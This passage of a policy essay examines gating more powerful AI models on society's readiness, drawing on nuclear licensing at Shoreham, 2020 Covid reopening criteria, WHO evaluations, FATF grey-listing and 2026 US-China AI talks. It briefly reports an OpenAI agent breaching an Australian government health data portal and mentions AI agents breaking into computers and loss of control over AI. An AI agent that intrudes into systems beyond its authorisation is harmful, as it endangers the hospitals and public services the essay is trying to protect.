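Once a measure decides whether a gate opens, people have a reason to improve the number without improving the defence. If the rule counts urgent patches, officials can call fewer patches urgent. Proxies only loosely connected to the defence are the easiest to manipulate. The Australian trial used the number of the country's software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for its number of cybersecurity professionals. A government could raise that figure, which was 1.8 million, by persuading students to open accounts. Inspectors can make gaming harder by deciding for themselves which patches are urgent and choosing which machines to check at random. They can also compare the results with figures that are harder to fake, such as the number of successful attacks.

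Attack figures, however, have the same problem as Covid-19 death counts, because those who look harder find more. In the Australian data, 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had had a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. Australian businesses may suffer more attacks or may be better at noticing them. A criterion that rewarded low numbers would encourage companies not to look. Inspectors could stage harmless attacks and count how many each company detects.

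Self-reported figures are easy to collect but hard to trust. About 70% of Australian businesses say they take preventive measures against cyberattacks, but that doesn't show whether the measures work. Auditors can correct such figures by checking a sample. If 95% of hospitals claim to have offline backups, and auditors find that nine out of ten claims are true, the better estimate is 85.5%. The health index avoids the problem by using only public information, which anyone can check. Ledesma and colleagues note that this can miss capacities that a country has but has not publicly documented.

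States might also be tempted to let AI grade their readiness. In the Australian trial, Claude gave the national plan for chemical and biological incidents a B minus against a NATO standard. If a state used such grades to decide whether to allow more powerful models, it would be relying on the opinion of a model whose developer might be waiting for permission.

Old data are a particular problem because frontier models change within months. The Australian trial took place in 2025 but used health index scores from 2021. Its finding that the military's health command had run no chemical and biological course since 2012 came from a 2019 source. Some of those results may have changed without anyone noticing. Gandhi and his co-authors suggest that later versions could track indicators over time. For a gate, each result could also have an expiry date, perhaps six months for patching and three years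 for a building's air quality.

Secrecy is harder to fix, because detailed results would help attackers. Publishing only a pass or fail would protect the country, but outsiders couldn't check the result. As a compromise, inspectors could publish the method and the number of tests immediately, and the details after operators have repaired the weaknesses. They could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the full results on the day of the test, as Anthropic does for software flaws. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the results, but not whether the inspectors had done the test well.

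### How sure is sure enough?

How accurate a measure of readiness must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose allowing more powerful models too early would do ten times as much harm as holding them back when society is ready. States should then allow them only if they are more than about 91% sure that society is ready, the point at which the expected harms are equal. If both mistakes did the same harm, the threshold would be 50%. An index that correctly sorts countries into the better or worse half 63% of the time would fall far short of the 91% threshold.

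Large random samples can support the conclusion that society is ready in narrow areas, such as how quickly hospitals patch and recover their systems or how DNA makers handle test orders. The results must be recent, and the pass mark must be based on what attackers can do with the new model. National drills and red-team exercises are better at showing a lack of readiness. A government's failure to switch off the servers in a drill is good evidence that it isn't ready, but a single success is only weak evidence of readiness. No available measure could justify confidence that society is ready for a loss of control over AI.

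An index can still guide spending. Even without a total score, the Australian trial suggested that the country could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, screening of chemical and biological purchases, training for chemical and biological attacks, cyber workforce and government cybersecurity. A government does not need to be 91% sure before it acts on such a list. If Australia strengthens the wrong item first, it loses some money and time but can correct the order the following year.

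## What happened when other fields made permission wait for readiness?

No government has held back an AI model until hospitals or power companies were ready for it. But since 1980, US law has made new nuclear power stations wait for emergency plans, and in April 2020 the US government published non-binding conditions for ending the first Covid-19 lockdowns.

### A licence that depends on the neighbours

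Before 1979, American regulators paid little attention to what people living near a nuclear plant would do after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (1988), later explained that they had assumed good design and careful operation made emergency plans unlikely to matter. That year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the operator and local governments were badly prepared to work together. In 1980, Congress told the NRC to make an adequate emergency plan a condition of an operating licence.

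The resulting rule, *Emergency plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars the NRC from licensing a new reactor without "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. This requires judging both the ability and the willingness to take those measures, and willingness proved much harder to judge.

FEMA, the federal emergency agency, assesses the plans of state and local governments, mainly by reading them. The NRC assesses the operator's plan and makes the final decision. In a licensing case, FEMA's finding stands unless somebody produces good evidence against it.

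A nuclear plant's emergency plans must meet 16 standards. Among other things, operators and officials need a way to warn everyone within about ten miles, an estimate of how long evacuation would take, and arrangements for treating contaminated patients. They must also hold periodic exercises that test major parts of the response, practise key skills in smaller drills, and correct whatever goes wrong. Roberts (1986) explained in a White House memo, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, that the NRC wanted the plant's plan tested in an exercise before it issued a licence.

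Under the rule, the NRC judges preparations by what is reasonable and feasible in the circumstances. It doesn't set a time limit for evacuating everyone or a required reduction in radiation doses. This lets one rule cover both a plant among farms and a plant near a city, but an operator cannot know in advance how much preparation will be enough.

The NRC licenses nuclear plants in steps. An operator may load fuel and run the reactor at up to 5% of its power before anyone has approved the emergency plans for the surrounding area. Once a plant has its full licence, the NRC normally gives it four months to correct a serious weakness in emergency planning before considering a shutdown, but the plant would have to shut down immediately if its emergency cooling system were unavailable. In practice, the NRC has treated readiness outside the plant as less urgent than safety inside it.

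### The county that would not plan

The Shoreham plant stood on the north shore of Long Island, New York. Its ten-mile zone lay entirely within Suffolk County or over water, according to the NRC, so a single county government could decide whether there was a local plan. The county started work on one in March 1982. Less than a year later, it told the NRC that preparedness for an accident at Shoreham "does not and will not exist" and asked the agency to end the licensing case.

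The county may have used its position to stop a plant it did not want, or it may have honestly concluded that nobody could protect people in that location. A regulator would find it hard to tell which, because either way there is no plan.

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which owned Shoreham, wrote its own plan, in which its employees would do jobs that normally belong to the authorities, such as directing traffic. The county then made it a crime to act as county officials in an emergency exercise that its legislature had not approved. Environmental Law Reporter (1986) records that a federal court overturned this law in February 1986, so the county could not stop the exercise. But according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987), an appeals court ruled a year later that the county could lawfully stay out of the planning.

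LILCO's staff held the exercise without state or county officials. GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that FEMA gave no overall verdict on the plan because opponents were challenging LILCO's legal authority to carry it out. FEMA also told the NRC that it was reluctant to judge any plan without local participation because it would have to guess too much.

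This is good evidence that an exercise can reveal things a written plan cannot, if the right people take part. LILCO could show how quickly its own employees reached their posts, but not whether the police would follow those employees' directions.

### What can a regulator do about a refusal?

In 1987 the NRC adopted a rule for nuclear plants where state or local governments refuse to take part in emergency planning. The proposal drew about 11,500 letters, as well as 27,000 form letters sent to Congress or the White House. The State of Illinois (1987) opposed it, arguing that state and local participation was essential. The rule applied to every future plant, but only two plants facing such a refusal were waiting for a licence: Shoreham, and Seabrook in New Hampshire.

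An operator using the rule must show that it falls short of the standards mainly because governments have refused to take part, and that it has made a sustained effort to persuade them. The NRC then judges the operator's plan against the same 16 standards, making allowance for things only a government can do and taking into account whatever the operator offers instead.

The most disputed part is the NRC's presumption that, in a real accident, officials would do their best to protect people and would generally follow the operator's plan, even if they have sworn never to cooperate. The NRC called this the "realism doctrine". Opponents can challenge the presumption that they would follow the operator's plan, for example by presenting a workable plan of their own that they would actually use. To do that, Suffolk County would have had to produce a workable plan, which it had said was impossible.

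A federal appeals court upheld the rule in September 1988 (Turk, 1988). The court found it reasonable to expect officials to use the only plan available. They would probably try, but they might not do it well. A police chief who had boycotted every exercise would be using the plan for the first time during an accident. The court also declined to consider whether local governments had the people and equipment to carry out the plan. The NRC conceded that no operator's plan was likely to protect people as well as one with full local participation.

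Timing made the condition harder to enforce. By the time Congress acted to keep a local refusal from blocking the licensing of almost finished plants, LILCO had spent billions of dollars. The NRC denied that money was its motive. Still, a regulator who first examines readiness when a plant is nearly complete must either refuse a license at great expense or relax the test. An AI developer that had already paid to train a model would put similar pressure on a readiness check before release, which is a reason to settle as many conditions as possible before training.

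### A licence for a plant that never opened

A licensing board settled the remaining disputes in LILCO's favour, and the NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence on 20 April 1989, more than six years after the county had asked it to end the case. The licence hardly mattered by then because, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, LILCO had agreed about six weeks earlier to hand the plant to a New York state agency for one dollar.

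LILCO had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on a plant that never supplied electricity. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the estimated cost of decommissioning at nearly $1 billion more, and attributes the closure largely to concerns about emergency planning. The organisation had challenged the 1987 rule in court, so it was not a neutral observer.

The county lost its legal attempt to stop the licence, but its refusal contributed to years of delay, and the state then removed the plant by agreement. The NRC had accepted in 1987 that refusing to take part could still block a plant indirectly. That did not happen at Seabrook, which received its licence in 1990 and went into operation even though Massachusetts had refused to plan for its side of the border.

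Nobody can show whether the closure was a mistake. Long Island lost a large source of electricity for nothing if an accident was very unlikely, but the county would have been proved right if one had happened and the roads had jammed.

A gate for AI could face the same kind of refusal. Suppose a regional health authority dislikes AI and won't tell inspectors how quickly its hospitals install software patches. Under a rule like the NRC's, the developer could offer to pay outside engineers to do the work, and inspectors would judge the result by the usual standard. That might be enough for patches, but it would not work for an order to shut down another company's servers, because a developer cannot buy government powers.

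### Smaller reactors, smaller zones

A ten-mile emergency zone is larger than some newer reactors need, because they contain less radioactive material. In 2023 the NRC introduced alternative requirements for small reactors and other new designs that base the size of the zone on the radiation dose people might receive. If the zone ends at the plant's fence, the operator needs no approved emergency plan for the area outside. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency preparedness*, operators of reactors licensed under a newer set of rules can also choose between this approach and the older standards.

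The change also makes blocking harder, because a county can't hold up a reactor by refusing to write a plan that isn't required. But it makes safety depend more on the dose calculation. If engineers underestimate how much radiation could escape, people outside the fence will have less protection than they need.

States could also match their conditions for each AI model to the risks it adds, but tests of a model are much less certain than estimates of how radiation spreads.

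### Reopening America in April 2020

On 16 April 2020, the White House published *Opening Up America Again*, which proposed conditions for lifting Covid-19 restrictions in three phases. On paper, a state had to meet every condition before the first phase, and meet them all again, with no sign of a rebound, before each later one. The World Health Organization published its own criteria the same week.

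| Area | White House | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the virus | Symptoms fall for 14 days, and so do either new cases or the share of tests that are positive | Transmission is under control |
| Testing | Health workers at risk have a robust testing programme | The health system can find, test and isolate every case and trace every contact |
| Hospitals | They can treat all patients without crisis measures | They can treat every case, and outbreaks in hospitals and care homes are kept to a minimum |
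| Workplaces and schools | Advice for each phase, but no condition | Preventive measures are in place |
| Travel | No condition | Officials can manage cases from abroad |
| The public | No condition | People understand the new situation and can adapt to it |

The WHO later added a number for the first row. The *Reopen Readiness Metric Tracker*, from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cites a WHO recommendation that the share of positive tests stay at or below 5% for two weeks.

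The White House's conditions for reopening mostly measured the outbreak, while the WHO's mostly measured society's ability to deal with it. The White House did list abilities that states should have, such as tracing contacts, supplying protective equipment and adding intensive care beds, but it described these as responsibilities rather than conditions and gave no numbers for them. A state where cases were falling could therefore qualify without being ready for them to rise again.

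Because states could also choose between counting cases and counting the share of positive tests, a state could pass while its cases rose. Suppose a state tests 10,000 people, mostly very ill, and 2,000 are positive. Two weeks later it tests 25,000 people, many of them healthy, and 3,000 are positive. Cases have risen by half, but the state passes because the positive share has fallen from 20% to 12%. These figures don't show whether the outbreak is growing or the state is detecting more of it.

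### How many states met the conditions?

*AP analysis* (Smith, Forster and Cassidy, 2020) reported on 7 May that 17 states did not appear to have had the required two-week fall in either cases or infection rates. Many of them were reopening anyway, including Alabama, Ohio and Utah. Georgia technically met the requirement because its share of positive tests was falling, though its cases and deaths were not steadily declining. More than half the states had begun to reopen or would soon do so, and most of these did not meet the criteria, according to a *New York Times* count summarised in KFF Health News' *The Tale Of Two New Mexico Mayors Highlights The Growing Chasm*.

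Stricter counts found fewer states ready to reopen. ProPublica's *States Are Reopening* tracked five measures based on the White House guidelines. The guidelines set no threshold for testing or hospital capacity, so ProPublica took its testing threshold (100 tests a day per 100,000 people) from other White House statements and its hospital threshold (30% of intensive care beds free) from New York. *Only one state has met federal criteria for reopening*, published by the left-leaning website The National Memo, reported that one state met all five. KFF Health News' *By Memorial Day All States Will Have Partially Lifted Restrictions* reported that by late May every state was easing its restrictions or about to, while only 16 had a downward trend.

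These counts differ partly because nobody had defined a "downward trajectory". The Associated Press averaged the figures over seven days. To decide when to reopen its own offices, the Environmental Protection Agency averaged them over three days and counted only statistically significant trends, according to *Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency’s Facilities Status Dashboard*. The data were unreliable too. ProPublica changed its map in May after *The Atlantic* reported that states might be inflating their test numbers, and noted that some states were combining different types of test.

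### Why did the conditions give way?

States that ignored the White House's conditions for reopening broke no law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *White House Issues Guidance on “Opening Up America Again”* (2020) pointed out, the day after the guidelines appeared, that they had no legal force. The guidelines left the decision to governors. When reporters asked President Trump about states that had reopened too early, he replied that he trusted the governors.

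Meanwhile, the economic pressure was enormous, with more than 33 million Americans applying for unemployment benefits in seven weeks. Nebraska's governor, Pete Ricketts, dismissed rising case numbers as a result of more testing and compared strict lockdowns to preventing road deaths with a speed limit of 5 miles per hour. He had a point about testing, but officials could use the same argument to dismiss almost any rise in cases.

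The states faced economic pressure and weak rules at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Binding conditions might have lasted longer, or governors might have persuaded Washington to relax them. Enforcement stops people from ignoring a condition, but they can still change it. The nuclear rule was legally binding, and the NRC still changed it to accommodate operators whose neighbours refused to plan.

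The economic gain from reopening early may have been small. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* (Ligo, Mahoney and colleagues, 2021) compared five states that reopened in late April with the other 45. Card spending recovered from 22% below its January level to 13% below in the five states, and from 23% below to 15% below in the others. The difference in recovery was 1.2 percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used state figures instead of county figures. However, card spending doesn't measure everything that mattered to governors, and a few weeks is a short time to judge by.

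### Did reopening make people ill?

Hospital data suggest that reopening did some harm. *US Trends in COVID-19–Associated Hospitalization and Mortality Rates* (Gupta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2021) covers 47 states up to the end of July 2020. Before reopening, the number of Covid-19 patients in hospital showed no clear trend. From 12 days after reopening, it rose by about 1.4 per 100,000 people a day. The change in the trend for deaths was not statistically significant.

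These figures depend on statistical adjustments for weather, differences between states and nationwide changes. Without those adjustments, the average number of patients was lower after reopening, at 13 per 100,000 compared with 26 before. The adjustments are reasonable, because the first wave was fading in places such as New York, but they cannot prove that reopening caused the rise. States also chose when to reopen, and those choices may reflect other differences between them.

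Caution did not always go with better results. Hospital numbers worsened more in states that reopened in phases than in states that reopened all at once. But the phased states had about twice as many patients per person on the day they reopened, so they may have been cautious because their situation was already worse.

Ligo and colleagues found that New York and Michigan waited to reopen until new cases were well below their peak. California and Arizona started to reopen when new cases were at or near their highest level of the lockdown, and cases then rose markedly. This fits the idea behind the White House criteria. But neither study compares all the states that met the criteria with all those that didn't, so the effect of the criteria remains unknown.

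### How far do these cases apply to AI?

A reactor is easier to prepare for than a frontier model. The danger to people nearby falls mostly within a known distance, so officials can list the towns, schools and roads that matter. A criminal with an AI model can attack any hospital connected to the internet. Engineers also understand how radiation spreads, and radiation doesn't adapt to defences the way attackers do. The NRC has applied its standards to many similar plants, whereas each gate for AI would apply to a model more capable than any before it.

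Mistakes are also easier to correct in the older cases. The NRC can shut down a plant, and in 2020 the White House told states to return to an earlier phase if infections rebounded, but published model weights cannot be recalled. Officials also received new figures on the virus every day, whereas criminals who use a model successfully have strong reasons to stay hidden.

No accident at an American nuclear plant since 1979 has required a mass evacuation, so nobody knows how well the exercises predict what would happen in one. The exercises are better evidence than a plan, but they have not been checked against a real disaster, as the Global Health Security Index was during Covid-19.

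The political problems carry over to AI better than the technical ones because they don't depend on the hazard. A gate for AI could also leave readiness to people who want the gate to stay shut, and hold up companies that have already spent billions. Lockdowns took away jobs and customers that people already had, whereas holding back a model mostly denies people benefits they have not yet seen. Voters may therefore not object much, and the strongest pressure to open the gate might come from developers and their investors. They are fewer than the unemployed of 2020 but better organised, and they would still be lobbying at the next gate.

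## Who would judge readiness across countries, and whose readiness would count?

A single national regulator decided the Shoreham nuclear plant's case, and one county's refusal still delayed the decision for years. No such regulator exists across countries, so the states with the compute cap would have to agree on who checks their hospitals, DNA makers and emergency agencies, and on what happens when one of them fails a check.

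Two international systems already send foreign experts to assess governments. Joint External Evaluations examine how well countries handle outbreaks, and the Financial Action Task Force examines how well they fight money laundering. The outbreak evaluations rely on countries' voluntary cooperation, whereas a bad result from the Task Force can cost a country billions.

### Five possible judges

A judge of readiness needs access to the facts, independence from anyone who wants a particular verdict, and a way to give its verdict consequences. The grades in the table are rough judgements.

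| Judge | Access to information | Independence | Power to impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High on models, low on hospitals | Low | They can hold back their own models |
| National AI institutes | High at home, low abroad | Medium | Depends on national law |
| Visiting peers | Whatever the host shows them | Medium | None, unless a list or penalty follows |
| Expert council under a treaty | Whatever the treaty grants | High, if no government can dismiss members | Could open or close the gate |
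| United Nations scientific panel | Mostly published research | Fairly high | None |

Developers know most about the next model, but they profit if society is judged ready for it. Outside auditors can help with only part of this problem. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover the companies' models and internal controls, so the auditors would have no reason to assess the readiness of other institutions, such as hospitals.

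National institutes such as AISI and CAISI can test models, and their governments could give them access to domestic hospitals and power companies. But the Chinese government is unlikely to accept an American agency's assessment of American readiness while American companies are waiting for permission to proceed.

A treaty council would be more neutral, though states might refuse to be bound by it. Finke points out that a member could weigh unemployment against the danger of rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious than they are. States would see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty and would be less likely to join.

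The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel summarises evidence, has no inspectors and covers only non-military uses. It could help define a good test of readiness, but it couldn't judge whether a particular country had passed.

These roles can be split up. Visiting peers could collect the evidence, a council could assess it, and the member states could vote.

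### How a Joint External Evaluation works

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country, require governments to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. For years the World Health Organization relied mainly on governments' own reports. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it introduced external evaluations in 2016. They work like this:

1. A government asks for an evaluation. Nobody can force it to.
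2. Its own officials score the country on dozens of indicators in 19 areas, such as laboratories, disease monitoring and emergency operations. The scale runs from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity).
3. A team from other countries and international organisations visits for about a week, questions the officials and inspects some sites.
4. The visitors and their hosts agree on final scores and on the most urgent improvements.
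5. The WHO publishes the report, and the government is expected to write a national plan with costs.

Visits by external evaluators matter because governments tend to rate themselves generously. Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, compared countries' own reports with external evaluations and found that the self-reported scores tended to be higher.

More than 100 countries have volunteered to be evaluated, which is impressive for a process that exposes weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that they act on the results. Nigeria scored 39% in 2017, gave its disease control centre a legal basis the following year, and scored 54% in 2023. But Covid-19 struck between the two evaluations and foreign donors paid for some of the work, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from being evaluated. Many other countries write a plan but never get the money to carry it out.

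A gate would change how governments behave during such a visit. A health ministry loses little by admitting to a score of 2, and doing so may attract donors. But the scores are settled by discussion, so if that 2 kept a more powerful AI model off the market, the ministry would come under pressure to argue for a 3.

### What the Financial Action Task Force adds

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

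Assessors from other countries first read a country's laws and rate them against each recommendation. They then spend about two weeks there interviewing officials, prosecutors and banks to judge whether the laws achieve 11 practical outcomes. A country with a strong law against money laundering can therefore get a low rating if its courts convict no one. FATF members debate the report before publishing it.

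A country with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can agree an action plan with it and put it on a public "grey list". Inspectors visit again before the country comes off the list. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, are on a separate "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take stronger measures against them.

The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors pay attention to it. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other troubles too, and a statistical model can only partly separate the effects of those troubles from the effect of listing. Still, governments act as though the list hurts. Morse (2019),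 in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to adopt laws that met the FATF's standard. Pakistan spent four years on the list and completed 34 required actions before it came off in 2022.

By the FATF's own count, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules by 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Its ratings for practical results are much lower, and nobody knows whether criminals launder less money. So there is good evidence that public listing changes laws, but much weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering. A readiness criterion that required only laws and plans would probably lead countries to adopt them, with little evidence that this made the countries better prepared.

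Powerful countries also face less risk of being listed. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying who owns companies, but did not list the country. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine had asked it to.

This model is also difficult to copy because grey-listing hurts the country that failed, whereas a closed gate mainly hurts countries with AI developers. A country without any could fail its inspection and lose almost nothing in the short run. The states would need a separate consequence for failing, such as public listing, or a reward for improving.

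### Four countries and three rules

In this example, whose figures are all invented, four countries have joined the agreement that caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP. Visiting inspectors score each country's readiness from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 70. Such a score has all the faults of an index, but it keeps the example short.

| Country | Hosts developers? | Readiness | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
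| Northland | Yes | 85 | 300 million |
| Eastland | Yes | 75 | 900 million |
| Westland | No | 65 | 200 million |
| Southland | No | 40 | 600 million |

Westland and Southland each improve by five points a year, while the other two stay where they are.

If the least ready country decides, the gate stays closed for six years because Southland scores 40. If only countries with developers count, the gate opens today. If the states weight the scores by population, the average is 65 and reaches the required 70 after two and a half years, when Southland is still at 52.5.

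| Rule | When the gate opens | Who gains | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least ready decides | After 6 years | Southland's people, if somebody uses the time to protect them | Any of the four |
| Only countries with developers count | At once | Developers and their customers | Northland or Eastland |
| Weighted by population | After 2.5 years | Populous countries, whose scores move the average most | Mainly Eastland, with 45% of the weight |

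Under the weighted rule, Southland cannot keep the gate closed by refusing to improve, because the gate opens if the other countries average about 83. Eastland could open it alone by raising its score from 75 to 87. The rule has the same fault as averaging cyber and biological defences, except that here one country's strong hospitals offset another's weak ones.

The states would also have to agree on what "exposed" means. If only 200 million of Southland's people use the internet, officials concerned with cyberattacks might leave out the other 400 million, which would raise the average to 71 and open the gate immediately. Leaving them out is hard to defend even for cyberattacks, because people who have never been online still need hospitals and the electricity grid. It makes no sense for a pandemic, since people can be infected whether or not they use the internet.

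The type of danger should affect the choice of rule. An outbreak that Southland's laboratories miss can reach Northland within days, so a minimum standard for detection in every country protects everyone. Synthesis screening also needs a minimum standard everywhere, because a criminal can order from a country that doesn't require it. A failed hospital network mostly harms people nearby, so if the other countries let the gate open before Southland's hospitals are ready, Southland bears most of the risk.

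### The case for poorer countries

Southland's government has a strong complaint about the second rule. It has no influence over what developers build and collects little tax from their profits, yet the country would suffer some of the worst damage. Power companies with few engineers take longer to restore power after an attack, and countries with few intensive care beds lose more people in the same outbreak.

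Northland could offer to keep its developers' new models out of Southland until Southland is ready. This is possible only if a company offers its model as a service rather than publishing the weights, and even then some users would get around the block. The restriction would also protect Southland poorly, because a criminal in Northland could use the model to attack a hospital in Southland, and the hospital's engineers would not have the model to defend it.

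Southland's government might still oppose the first rule. If a new model could help nurses diagnose patients where there is no doctor, a six-year delay would lead to deaths in Southland too. Other countries would also blame Southland for the delay. Some poorer countries would rather have the model early, along with money to prepare for it.

China has presented itself as an advocate for developing countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised in July to help them build their AI capabilities, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He promoted open-source AI as part of the answer. Open models would give Southland's engineers better tools at low cost, but anyone who wants to attack Southland would have the same tools.

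The obvious remedy is for the other countries to help pay for Southland's preparations. If their help let Southland improve by 15 points a year instead of five, it would be ready in two years. If each year of delay costs Northland and Eastland £20 billion in lost benefits, saving four years is worth up to £80 billion to them, probably far more than the laboratories and engineers would cost. However, Southland might then profit from being unready. The donors could reduce this risk by agreeing the total at the start and paying for results, such as each hospital that passes a recovery test.

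Some defences are also easy to share. Southland can adopt another country's screening law and use the same software as other countries. Sewage sampling, trained repair crews and a trusted emergency agency take longer, because somebody has to build them locally and keep paying for them.

### Why would a government tell the truth?

A government that wants to delay AI can leave its plans unwritten, as Suffolk County did. It doesn't have to lie, and inspectors would find it hard to tell whether it was unwilling to prepare or too poor. A government that wants the next model soon is tempted to claim defences it doesn't have. Neither government wants to publish which of its power stations are easiest to attack.

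Some countries won't report on time. Finke gives the example of the Paris Agreement on climate change, whose 194 parties had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025. Only 57 had done so by September, even though the plans contained no military secrets.

Random checks are fairly good at catching false claims. Suppose a state claims to have 20 defences, and four of those claims are false. Inspectors who check five claims at random have about a 72% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking ten raises the chance to about 96%. The checks need not be hostile, since the state could run the tests itself while foreign observers choose which hospitals to test and watch whether patients still get treatment.

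The observers wouldn't have to see network diagrams, and they would have to keep the details secret. Nuclear inspectors work under somewhat similar rules, since they enter sensitive sites and have to protect what they learn. Finke argues that states accepted that much intrusion because they feared nuclear war. Governments that fear AI less than they feared nuclear war will accept less intrusion. Without any inspectors, suspicions are hard to settle. For example, the United States and Russia have each accused the other of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection body.

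A time limit helps against a state that stays unready on purpose, whereas confidential inspection doesn't. The four countries could agree that Southland may hold the gate closed for at most two years after the promised money arrives. After that, the others could vote to go ahead without Southland. The limit would be unfair to a country that tried hard and failed, so inspectors would have to record whether the money came and what it bought.

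Combining the three rules seems better to me than using any one alone. Countries with developers would have to meet the full standard, because they control the models and can afford it. Every member would have to meet a lower minimum for outbreak detection and DNA screening, with help to reach it and a limit on how long a shortfall could delay the others. Southland's hospitals would still be weak when the gate opened, and the agreement should include an open acknowledgement of this and continued funding to improve them.

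### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China, which have the leading developers, are not discussing any of this. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran. SI, or "super intelligence", is his name for AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a report from the same day in which Trump said that both he and Xi want regulations. He may mean national rules, which would make the two statements compatible, but neither statement implies that more powerful models should wait until hospitals are ready.

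Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said that American laboratories need to stay ahead because their lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US government tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

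China's government talks more about cooperation, but it hasn't asked for a slower pace in these talks either. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 at which the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". A readiness gate could look like one because it might keep China behind the United States for as long as anyone was unready.

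### What has come of the dialogue?

The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm over Claude Mythos Preview revived interest in US-China talks in spring 2026. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and he left chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Global Times reports that they held their first dialogue on AI that month as part of trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

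A few days later, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. Their statements, set side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promise to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, but neither statement mentions limits on training or release.

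By mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly and that he expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

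According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should always take part in major military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's vaguer account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

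The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that for such a channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need an agreed threshold and technical staff. He thinks an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly fit Triolo's description,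 but perhaps not Chan's.

Chinese participants have similar questions. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republishes a commentary that lists what the November talks might settle, including a shared definition of a major risk, a deadline for reporting and some consequence for failing to report. Such a consequence would go well beyond what the two governments have announced. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system. That would still be a condition on developers, and any condition on the readiness of the wider society would come later, if at all.

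Other countries have no part in the channel. VOA reports that Australia traced a breach of a government health data portal to an OpenAI agent, and Canberra would not necessarily have learned anything from an alert system between Washington and Beijing. Britain hopes to bring more countries in. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a report by Politico, describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to agree an AI safety pact in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese consent. The FATF began with 16 members, but they included the G7 countries, which controlled much of the world's banking. A group of middle powers without the leading AI developers would have much less to withhold.

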